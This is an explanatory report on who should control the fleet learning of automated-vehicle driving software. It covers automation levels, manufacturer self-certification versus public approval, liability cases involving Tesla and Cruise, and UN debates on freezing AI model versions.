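# Who should control self-learning AI in automated vehicles, and how far societies should depend on it

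## How vehicles learn, and who has a hand in it

Automated vehicles are cars, buses and lorries in which software does some or all of the driving. Developers write less and less of that software by hand. Instead, they train it on recordings of traffic, many of them from vehicles already on the road. The trained software then steers and brakes without approval from anyone on board. In June 2017, the Ethics Commission of the German transport ministry (then abbreviated BMVI) asked in the introduction to *Automated and Connected Driving* how much dependence on such systems people should accept in return for more safety, mobility and convenience. It also asked what precautions would keep the systems controllable and transparent, and leave people in charge of their own data.

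The minister, Alexander Dobrindt, had asked the Commission for ethical guidelines on automated and connected driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14-member Commission, which included lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists, an auxiliary bishop, the president of the motoring club ADAC and the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations. Two members came from carmakers. One was Volkswagen's head of research and development, and the other was Daimler's board member for legal affairs. The members first met in September 2016 and split the work among five groups, one of which dealt with responsibility for software and infrastructure. Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the resulting 20 guidelines on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). *German Government to adopt ethical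 rules for automated driving*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the government adopted an action plan on the guidelines that August.

### Who does what at each level

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides a rough scale of dependence. SAE International, an association of engineers, drew up this standard jointly with the standards body ISO. Its six levels differ in who performs each part of the driving: steering, accelerating and braking; watching the surroundings and reacting to them; and the fallback, which is whatever someone has to do when the system fails or reaches the edge of its operating conditions (the roads, speeds, weather and places for which its maker designed it).

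| Level | Steers, accelerates, brakes | Watches the road | Takes over when needed | Answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Driver |
| 1 | Human and system: one steers, the other controls speed | Human | Human | Driver |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when the system asks or a fault is evident | Depends on who was driving at that moment |
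| 4 | System, within its operating conditions | System | System | Manufacturer and operator, if the vehicle is driverless |
| 5 | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System | Manufacturer and operator |

SAE's levels describe technical roles and don't cover the law, so the last column draws on other sources. For levels 1 and 2, it follows *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024), which treats the driver as formally responsible for the whole task. For driverless vehicles, it follows the BMVI Ethics Commission, which placed accountability with the manufacturer and the operator. For the levels in between, the Commission mainly asked that everyone be able to tell, at any moment, who is driving. National laws may differ on any of these points.

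Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance; the term "automated driving system" applies only from level 3. People's dependence on the system changes most sharply at levels 3 and 4. Up to level 2, a person can hand over steering, braking and accelerating but keeps watching the road, and so can correct a mistake as it happens. At level 3, the person may look away but, as the "fallback user", must be ready to take over on request. Whether people can do so in time is a separate research question. At level 4, nobody needs to be ready. In SAE's own example, a passenger is asleep when the motorway ends, and the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop. Level 5 covers more places and weather conditions but changes little for the person on board.

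Under SAE International's definitions, a system at levels 1 to 3 must disengage immediately when the user asks, but one at level 4 or 5 may delay. The manufacturer sets the level by stating what the feature is for and what the human has to do, so the level cannot be determined by testing how the vehicle behaves. A system might drive for weeks without a mistake and still be level 2 because its maker expects someone to supervise. The level applies to whichever feature is engaged rather than to the car, so one car can be at level 2 in town and at level 3 in a motorway jam.

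The scale covers dependence during a trip. It leaves out two other kinds that worried the Commission. Individual dependence means that a person has lost the ability or the practical option to drive without the system. Societal dependence means that a transport system cannot work acceptably once the vehicles or their networks stop.

### Learning before use and learning in use

An automation level also doesn't indicate how the software acquired its skill or whether it can still change. The BMVI Ethics Commission usefully distinguished learning systems from self-learning ones. Developers train a learning system, such as software that identifies objects, during development and then leave it unchanged in use. A self-learning system keeps improving itself while the vehicle operates. Such systems already existed in 2017, in functions that adapt a car's handling to its driver. The Commission noted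 that the longer these vehicles run, the more they differ in what they have learned. It wanted self-learning kept separate from safety-critical functions until there was enough certainty about it. The case for public approval relies heavily on this rule.

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers set during training and then fixed. Its behaviour still depends on sensor input. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, give the example of recurrent networks, whose memory cells carry traces of earlier inputs forward. A car with fixed weights can therefore treat the same cyclist differently on two occasions, depending on what came just before, even though it has learned nothing in between.

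People who talk about cars that learn usually mean a mixture of the two. In fleet learning, a developer collects data from many vehicles, retrains the software centrally and sends the new version back to all of them. Between updates, each vehicle counts as a learning system even though it runs a fixed version. Over a year, the fleet's software changes a good deal as a result of the data its vehicles collect.

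### The fleet learning loop

The learning loop begins with choosing which data to record. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce far more data than is worth keeping, so small programs called triggers pick out moments to record during the drive. According to *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026), a simple rule such as "record whenever the car brakes hard" takes almost no onboard computing power, while a trigger that responds to the meaning of a scene takes more. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a separate AI model, the Critic, to search its driving logs for poor driving, as its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes. Feedback from riders and local communities also influences the selection.

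Then someone has to rank what came in. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, condense the ideas current in the field into a score for the value V of a scene:

V = w₁R + w₂U + w₃D

R stands for how dangerous the scene is by physical measures, U for how uncertain the current model is about it, and D for how far it lies from anything in the existing training data. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts. The score changes over time, because as the model becomes more certain about a scene, U falls and the scene moves down the list. A developer who sets w₁ high will train the fleet mostly on near-collisions, and one who sets w₃ high will collect unusual scenes. The developer currently makes the judgement about which is better, because the formula does not determine it.

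The next step is labelling, which marks what is in a recording and which behaviour the model should copy or avoid. Without labels, a recording is of little use for training. People label precisely but are slow and expensive, while software can label in bulk but introduces noise and misalignment. Xu and colleagues would have people label the scenes that are rare or critical to safety and leave routine ones to software. Waymo goes beyond labelling when its vehicle handles an event badly. It generates a better alternative and trains on that, so the company's idea of good driving enters the data directly.

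Retraining takes place centrally, on computers far larger than any vehicle could carry. In part, the model learns by imitating expert drivers. Xu and colleagues describe a known weakness of this method, which is that the model eventually gets into a situation its experts never faced, and small errors then compound. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards and penalties for the results of its own actions, preferably in simulation, where crashes injure no one. Waymo trains very large "teacher" models this way and compresses their skill into smaller "student" models that can run on board in real time.

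Simulation is also a way to test driving software. Replaying a recorded drive is a poor test because the other cars behave as they did originally, whatever the new software does. In closed-loop simulation, they react. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports tens of billions of simulated miles, in which the Critic checks whether a correction has worked. The company warns that without a good Critic, its driving software would risk "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so a gap in what that model has learned about traffic could affect all three. Waymo also uses expert human judgement and releases software only if its safety framework shows no unreasonable risk, but it runs these checks itself too.

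A developer can also test a new version in "shadow mode", where the software receives live sensor data on an ordinary trip and computes what it would do while a human or the old version drives. The developer then looks at where its choices differ from the actual driving. Xu and colleagues list shadow mode among the sources of training data, so it supplies data at the start of the loop as well as a test near its end. Like replay, shadow mode does not show what the new version's manoeuvres would have led to, because the vehicle never carries them out.

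Manufacturers usually release new software to a few vehicles first, and to the rest if nothing goes wrong. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026) describes how over-the-air updates let manufacturers change a vehicle's functions remotely throughout its life. How much owners learn about these changes varies. In *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (October 2026), 24/7 Wall St. relayed a post by the Tesla watcher Sawyer Merritt saying that a new version of the company's supervised driving software was going out to cars with the same release notes as before. The outlet guessed that the update contained bug fixes, and owners could do little more than guess themselves.

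### One version for all, or a different one in every car

If each car instead learned alone, adjusting its weights after every near miss, it might come to suit its owner's commute better than any central version could. But Ullrich and colleagues point out that even slight fine-tuning changes a network's weights and so makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. If a million cars tuned themselves overnight, an examiner would face a million different, untested systems. Cars also wouldn't share what they had learned, such as how to handle a confusing junction.

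Fleet learning leaves only one version of the software to examine, or a few, because hardware differs. Fortune (2025), for example, reported that Tesla's development had split and that not all its cars would get the performance of the latest software. The drawback of fleet learning is that mistakes reach every vehicle, as lessons do.

In 2026, vehicles on the road normally learn the task of driving through fleet learning. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) names Tesla, Aurora and Momenta among the companies with such a loop, and puts Tesla's intake at more than 9 billion miles by early 2026. People supervised those miles, whereas the more than 200 million that Waymo reported in August 2026 were all driven without a human driver. Waymo argues that a system learns more from such miles, because a human supervisor steps in during the situations it most needs to experience. Waymo has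 a commercial interest in that argument, though the point about supervisors is plausible. Self-learning in the Commission's strict sense still seems confined to peripheral functions such as adapting to a driver's style. Xu and colleagues, writing in October 2026, treat the move from static offline training to continuous training and testing as still to come. For now, disputes about who controls self-learning vehicles are therefore mostly about who controls the fleet loop.

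### End-to-end models

The kind of driving software affects how much that control is worth. Older systems work as a chain of modules: one recognises objects, the next predicts where they will go, another plans a path, and the last turns the plan into steering and braking. Engineers can inspect each module, but errors build up from one to the next. An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single trainable model that turns sensor data into driving actions. Xu and colleagues trace the idea from early experiments such as ALVINN, through designs that keep recognisable modules but train them together, to recent models that also generate possible futures of a scene. According to Fortune, Tesla moved its city driving to an end-to-end network in 2024 and its motorway driving at the end of that September, giving up hand-written commands. An engineer who dislikes how the car passes cyclists may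 be able to change a rule in a modular system, but the main way to change an end-to-end model's behaviour is to change the examples or the rewards and train it again, so choosing the training data also means choosing how the car should behave.

Developers disagree about how far to take this. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports the view of Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software, that such a network can pick up subtle value judgements from real driving. Gros and colleagues object that nobody can properly explain or correct a judgement that exists only in the weights. Waymo has moved from many specialised models to a few large ones, but it rejects a purely end-to-end design. A separate AI-based layer in the car checks every path the main model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. A Waymo executive quoted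 in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) explained that the best models still hallucinate and a car has no refresh button. Regulation has not caught up with either design. Tesla's *Article 39* page, which argues for admitting its supervised system in the EU, lists neural-network learning first among the conflicts with existing UN rules.

### Four powers and the parties who might hold them

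The BMVI Ethics Commission mapped ten places in connected traffic where responsibility could lie, from the driver's seat to a server for data services. A slightly simplified list of candidates for control starts with the driver and the owner, followed by the manufacturer, the software supplier and, for robotaxis and buses, the fleet operator. Network operators carry the data, and road authorities manage streets and traffic. A vehicle regulator decides what may go on sale or stay in use, and the state, through parliament, writes the rules for all the others. One company can fill more than one of these roles. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the ITF, an intergovernmental think tank on transport, uses the British term "authorised self-driving entity" for whoever puts a vehicle forward for approval and notes that this may be the manufacturer, a software designer or a joint venture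 of the two.

Control covers four powers that these parties could have: deciding what the software learns, releasing a version of it, stopping vehicles, and seeing the data. A party can have any one of these powers without the others.

Whoever sets the triggers, ranking weights, labels and rewards decides what the software learns. Today the developer sets them, and riders contribute complaints. Outsiders could influence this learning indirectly. If an authority tests every version against a common catalogue of difficult traffic scenarios, developers will train for what is in it. The Commission included such a catalogue in its map and assigned it to a state-certified body.

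Releasing a version means approving it to drive on public roads. Waymo decides this under its own safety framework; elsewhere an authority may have to agree first. Holding a version back can also do harm, because cars keep driving with the old fault in the meantime. The Commission therefore wanted manufacturers to keep monitoring and improving systems they had already delivered. It gave owners little room to refuse updates, suggesting that a car missing a critical update should show that the automated function concerned is unavailable.

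The power to stop vehicles is spread most widely. At levels 1 to 3, a driver can switch the system off immediately, but a passenger at level 4 can only request a stop. A fleet operator can call in its vehicles, a manufacturer can disable a function remotely, and a regulator can withdraw permission. A hacker may also be able to stop vehicles, and a network operator can stop them by accident if they cannot run without a connection.

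The Commission wrote that keepers and users should decide whether anyone passes on or uses the data from their vehicles. This principle is in tension with the Commission's own map, which shows nearly all vehicle data going first to the manufacturer's servers, and with its acceptance that manufacturers must analyse some of these data to meet their responsibility for safety. The Commission declined to recommend whether the manufacturer or a neutral organisation should run the servers, and left the choice to parliament. ITF wants the authorities to receive mandatory reports of safety-relevant incidents, together with figures on the distances driven and the conditions, which are needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

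Access to the data largely determines how useful the other powers are. A regulator may be entitled to refuse a version, but if it cannot see the version's training data or how earlier versions behaved, it has to take the developer's word. Whoever receives the data must also be able to interpret it, and ITF observes that people with those skills work mostly in private companies. A company that writes its own driving software and runs its own robotaxis starts with the data, the skills and a large part of all four powers.

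## The case for leaving control with manufacturers

Developers already run most of the fleet learning loop, and the simplest option is to leave control with them. Supporters argue that a developer can find and repair a fault sooner than anyone else, and that the law can hold it liable when it doesn't. They can hold this view without believing that companies are especially trustworthy. They also argue that a regulator with a say over every new version would slow repairs without being liable for the delay.

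### Knowledge, speed and payment

A developer's engineers know which recordings a version of the driving software was trained on, where it drove badly in simulation and what has changed since the last release. An outside examiner would have to reconstruct all this from documents the same engineers wrote, and compete with private companies for staff who can interpret them.

Repairs need to be fast because every vehicle running a faulty version is at risk until the repair arrives. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps involved. The vehicle first stops using the unsafe function, or uses it only where it can do no harm, and reports to the manufacturer. The manufacturer looks for the cause in its data and works out which combinations of hardware and software share the fault. It then checks whether a repair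 would disturb other functions, and tests everything again. If an authority had to approve each repair, that would add another step before the vehicles received it.

That argument is strong for urgent repairs but weaker for other updates. Manufacturers also update vehicles to handle new traffic signs, improve performance or make the ride more comfortable, and a comfort update can wait for an examiner. Marko and colleagues warn that a repair may have side effects on functions engineers had already proven. They therefore think manufacturers must consider some form of re-certification, despite the financial cost.

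An operator can also limit the harm before a fix is ready. In 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). But operators don't always correct faults quickly. Waymo's cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

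The argument about payment comes from the economics of law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a software fault, that is nearly always the developer, because one repair reaches the whole fleet. A repair is worth making when

B < N × p × L

A repair is worth making if B < NpL, where B is the cost of the repair, N the number of vehicles with the fault, p the chance that the fault causes an accident in any one of them, and L the average loss from such an accident. Suppose 100,000 cars share a fault that will cause an accident in one of them, with a loss of $10 million. A repair that costs $4 million is then worth making. A developer that has to pay for every such accident will make the repair out of self-interest, so no regulator needs to tell it which faults to repair.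 If it expects to escape some of the payments, it may not make repairs that are worth making.

### Auditing the company instead of the model

Supporters of manufacturer control usually accept some public oversight. Under their approach, the authority would examine a company's safety management system, which is how the company finds and controls risks over a system's life, but would leave the checking of individual models to the company.

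In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed extending this approach to AI at a session of the UN's working group on AI in vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises the plan. An "AI Management System" would join the management systems that manufacturers already maintain for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover five areas:

- the data, from collection to disposal
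- the development of models
- verification and validation, which means testing whether a model meets its specification and suits its purpose
- change control, meaning the rules on who may change what, and what needs testing afterwards
- monitoring in operation

The first two areas include the choices of recordings, labels and rewards that determine what a fleet learns. An auditor could ask, for instance, why the company ranks near-collisions above unusual scenes and who made that decision.

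Under the Dutch proposal, model updates would need no new approval, and authorities would not have to devise AI tests for each product. Approval of a particular neural network would last only until the next retraining, but approval of the company's process for choosing data, testing and deciding on a release could last through hundreds of updates, as long as the company follows that process. Manufacturers already agree to freeze each version before release, so auditors would also have a fixed version to trace back through the records. The proposal requires no particular technology, so it would suit end-to-end models as well as modular software.

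Much would depend on what happened after the first audit. Because the Dutch plan is only a presentation, it is still undecided whether auditors would return every year or every three years, and whether they could pick an update at random and trace it back to its data. If a failed audit did not stop releases, the system would be little more than paperwork. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group has until June 2027 to submit a formal document, which will be a reference text and not a regulation.

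The plan builds on existing industry standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading a scene in low sun. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. METI, Japan's economy ministry, expects it to help these organisations avoid AI risks and respond to those that arise.

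ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is more specific to vehicles. According to its scope clause, available from the British standards body BSI, it covers AI in safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors. It also describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains.

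ISO/PAS 8800 has limits that matter for fleet learning. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, which make up most new driving software. It also leaves out the development of AI elements outside the vehicle and offers no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. These tools make up much of the learning loop and include automatic labelling, learned simulators and models like Waymo's Critic. A manufacturer could therefore follow the standard carefully in the car and still have little guidance on the AI that selects and grades the car's training data.

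According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group's April 2026 catalogue lists 23 risks, from poisoned data to gaps in testing, and matches them to ISO/PAS 8800 and other frameworks. The United Kingdom proposed adding six organisational risks, including that a company's safety processes may decay over time and that the people who verify a model may not be independent of those who developed it. Both are reasons to audit companies repeatedly.

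Auditors would still need to know what a good process looks like. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one speaker at the UN forum for vehicle regulations pointed out that several rules, including those on brakes and steering, require a functional safety assessment, although there is no UN framework for assessing AI. The lack of a framework was one reason for setting up the working group. Until there is one, an authority can check that a company follows its own procedures but has little basis for judging those procedures inadequate.

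### How the United States does it

The United States comes closest to leaving control with manufacturers. They certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Sidley. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards, which by law must be specific and objective. Under the type approval used in the European Union, by contrast, an authority must test and approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it.

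The standards cover features such as brakes, mirrors and crash protection. None yet tests how well software drives, so a company that certifies a robotaxi makes no formal declaration about its driving. In September 2026, the US Department of Transportation, in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, promised the first federal standards for the competency of automated vehicles. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, adds that the strategy includes rules for driverless lorries and freight corridors that cross state lines.

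In July, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency's planned standards would define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, so that a manufacturer could know for certain whether its vehicle complied. Claims Journal reports that officials want to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends. Manufacturers would presumably still certify the results themselves. NHTSA is also removing requirements written for human drivers. It has proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles and is considering the same for mirrors.

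For now, American oversight starts mostly after a vehicle is on the road. In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or level 2 driver assistance was active at impact or shortly before. Under the looser June 2025 version, companies had five days to report a serious crash, such as one involving a death or an airbag deployment, and reported less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly. The order did not require companies to report the distance driven, so the reports alone cannot give a crash rate.

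A pattern in such reports, or in complaints from the public, can lead NHTSA to open a defect investigation. The investigation begins with a preliminary evaluation and may proceed to an engineering analysis, for which the agency can demand documents and data. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can ask for a recall and, if the company refuses, order one. Companies usually act first, and a manufacturer that discovers a safety defect itself must notify the agency within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge.

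A recall of driving software is often carried out through an over-the-air update rather than a visit to a workshop. The company must describe the defect and the remedy in a public filing, which it does not have to do for an ordinary update, even one that changes how the car drives. The company is the first to judge which kind of update it is releasing.

NHTSA also issues voluntary guidance, which it began revising on 31 July 2026. It has proposed 15 chapters, including safety management systems, safety cases, vehicle behaviour after a crash, and monitoring and improvement after deployment. It will publish drafts chapter by chapter and take comments until at least July 2027, according to its presentation to UN regulators, listed by GlobalAutoRegs. These topics overlap heavily with a global technical regulation on automated driving systems, drafted at the UN alongside the type-approval rule,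 UN Regulation No. 185. NHTSA asked for comments on that draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the UN text into American law, but expects it to influence what regulators and companies regard as credible evidence of safety.

In 2017, the House of Representatives passed a bill on automated vehicles, the SELF DRIVE Act, but the Senate never passed it. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced a new bill with the same name. It would clarify and extend NHTSA's authority over automated driving systems and aims to replace the various state rules with a federal framework.

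Some of those state rules are much stricter than the federal ones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one and for deployment. The department ties its permits to stated operating conditions and can suspend them immediately if it considers a vehicle an unreasonable risk. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Since July 2026, a 2024 state law has allowed police to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. In other states, a company may need little more than insurance and registration.

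### Who pays when the system drives

The German Ethics Commission applied the ordinary principles of product liability to damage caused while an automated driving system is active. Accountability that used to lie with the driver alone therefore shifts to manufacturers and operators. The Commission also assigned accountability to the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law, so the state shares some of it.

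Someone other than the manufacturer may have to pay first. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle is liable to the victim regardless of fault, and the keeper's insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The incentive works only if the insurer's claim succeeds, which may be difficult. In October 2026, Japan told UN regulators that end-to-end systems offer little insight into their decisions and that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, so investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

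The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 helps claimants with this problem. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the vehicle was sound when sold if a later update under its control caused the defect. If a company fails to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes a defect until the company proves otherwise.

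The best-known American case involved driver assistance, for which the driver is formally responsible. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

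Tesla blamed McGee. That defence had worked in an earlier trial over a driver who had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025). But Benavides was a bystander who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot, and the judge let the main defect claims go to a jury. In August 2025, the jurors put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, Marquette reports. They awarded about $43 million in compensation from Tesla and $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side, calls it the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

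Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). Afterwards, it asked for judgment in its favour, a new trial or an amended award. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. The case went to a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive awards deter useful innovation and that Florida law sets this limit, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 that relays Electrek.

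The verdict lends some support to the case for manufacturer control. If a jury holds a company one-third responsible when a human was supposed to be watching, a company whose system drives alone can hardly expect to pay less. But more than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, and the appeal was still under way in July 2026. A developer can replace its driving software many times in that period, so any damages come long after the decisions that led to them, perhaps when other people are in charge.

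Other lawsuits end without a judgment on the product. In September 2026, Tesla settled another case over an Autopilot death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). A settlement compensates the family but gives the public no finding on whether the system was defective. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reported in October that a federal appeals court had undone a class action, which had combined many small claims from owners who say Tesla misled them about its cars' self-driving abilities.

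Control and liability may also fall to different companies when one writes the driving software and another sells the car. The United Kingdom and its vehicle approval agency have examined whether the driving system could be approved on its own under UN rules, as tyres and lights are. The difficulties they list include unclear legal responsibility and suppliers withholding information, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The argument that the party in control also pays is therefore most convincing for a company like Waymo, which develops the software and runs the service itself.

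### When the company holds the evidence

The main objection to manufacturer control is that the evidence of a failure usually sits on the manufacturer's own servers. If q is the share of its failures for which the company ends up paying, it has a financial reason to repair a fault only when

B < q × N × p × L

In the earlier example, an accident costing $10 million justified a $4 million repair. If the company expects to pay for only 30% of such accidents, its expected bill falls to $3 million, so leaving the fault alone is cheaper than repairing it. A company that controls the data can also lower q by disclosing less.

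The Benavides case shows how important such data can be. Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find a key recording from the crash. A specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025. Tesla denied hiding the data on purpose. The jury saw the recording, but families who could not afford a specialist might never have obtained it.

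In 2023, Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, withheld information from its regulators. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then began pulling the car over, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown its officials video only up to the first stop, and that they learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. The firm blamed the failure more on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators than on a plan to deceive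 them.

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had invested in the business. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities commission $112,500. In November 2024, it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. California did far more damage to the company by suspending its state permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise soon halted driverless operations across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

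Cruise's downfall suggests that concealment can destroy a company, and supporters of manufacturer control rely on that kind of deterrent. Their opponents can point out that the decisive action came from a public authority with the power to take vehicles off the road immediately. A federal framework that replaced state rules might remove that power unless it gave NHTSA a similar one.

One of supporters' replies to the objection about evidence is to make the payments larger. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in 1998 that if a company pays for only one in every four of its failures, each payment has to be four times the loss to preserve the incentive. Punitive damages of three times the compensation, the limit that the attorneys general want in Benavides, would bring the total to four times the loss. That limit would be too low for a company that escaped payment more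 often. The jury in Benavides awarded punitive damages of nearly five times the compensation, but jurors also use punitive damages to express condemnation, and nobody knows what share of their failures companies actually pay for.

Mandatory reporting is the more direct remedy. NHTSA's order required Cruise to report the crash, so prosecutors could pursue the company for leaving out the dragging. But the order did not reveal the dragging, because Cruise still wrote the report. According to Sidley, the draft UN regulation would also require vehicles to carry a recorder for safety-related data, protected against manipulation. The data would have to be retrievable in standard formats, and the manufacturer would have to supply the information needed to interpret them. Investigators could then check a company's account against the recording.

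The draft also requires periodic independent audits of a manufacturer's safety management system, both internal and external. The Cruise case supports this kind of process oversight. Testing the driving software might have revealed the faulty pullover, but not that the company would send its regulator an incomplete report when 100 of its employees knew the facts. An auditor who traced a few crash reports from the vehicle to the regulator might have noticed how easily facts were omitted. That auditor would need access to the original data and would have to answer to someone other than the company paying for the audit.

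## The case for public approval of what vehicles have learned

Supporters of public approval want that auditor to work for the state, and want the state to be able to refuse a new version of the driving software before any vehicle receives it. They argue first that people outside the car, such as cyclists, have no contract with the manufacturer and cannot choose which software the cars around them use, so somebody has to check it for them.

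The German Ethics Commission gave this job to the state. Under rule 3 of *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the public sector must guarantee the safety of the systems it admits to public roads, so driving systems need official licensing and monitoring. Rule 2 allows a system to be licensed only if it is expected to do less harm than human drivers. The system may still have accidents that no available technology could prevent, as long as the overall balance is favourable.

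Rule 18 permits self-learning systems to the extent that they make driving safer, and only if they meet the safety requirements for functions that affect control of the vehicle. The Commission also wants to keep self-learning out of safety-critical functions for now. Together, these positions put the burden of proof on whoever wants the car to learn in use.

States already license drivers and approve vehicles separately. Drivers must show that they are physically fit, know the rules and can drive, while vehicles must meet technical standards. ITF argues that neither procedure suits a vehicle whose software is also its driver. A driving licence rests largely on trust, since an examiner watches the driver only briefly and the driver then keeps learning for decades. Software deserves less of this trust because a bad habit in a fleet's software affects many cars rather than one.

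### How regulators settled on frozen versions

Many countries take their vehicle rules from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Governments vote there, and manufacturers, suppliers and motoring organisations join the discussion. The forum's working party on automated vehicles has dealt with AI since 2020.

An early dispute followed Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). The Russian delegate said it was impossible to verify the performance of AI systems. He wanted regulators to treat AI as ordinary software, set no requirements for its design and leave its risks to audits. The delegate from CLEPA, which represents European suppliers of car parts, disagreed. He argued that testers can judge a system by its outputs without looking inside, and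 can estimate its performance statistically. He also named continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to learning across a fleet, as an issue for regulators. The testing methods he defended work only if the system does not change between the test and its use on the road.

The following year was spent largely on definitions. According to the meeting records published with France and Germany's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Canada and SAE International wanted to agree on terms before anyone wrote guidance.

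By September 2022, carmakers had accepted in principle that new versions of AI software need approval. In the debate on UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the motoring federation FIA said it was taking a conservative position and so preferred narrow AI and supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. OICA, the international association of carmakers, agreed with FIA about online learning, the regulators' term for learning in use. Its delegate supported the view that new versions of AI software relevant to type approval need approval before deployment. The delegate from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, wanted developers to freeze and test AI software before deployment. The US delegate questioned the need to regulate AI at all.

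In May 2023, carmakers and suppliers presented CLEPA and OICA's joint paper, *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). They considered the existing UN regulations still effective for the AI then in vehicles. The French delegate welcomed the principle that developers validate software and then freeze it. ITU's delegate also praised this sequence and advised regulators to consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products. He added that even a map data update could make a driving system perform worse. A frozen model can therefore start to behave differently when something it relies on changes.

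Manufacturers had clear reasons to agree to freezing. Their engineers can test a fixed version, and a recall notice can identify it. If every car learned on its own, a manufacturer might have to answer in court for behaviour that none of its staff had observed.

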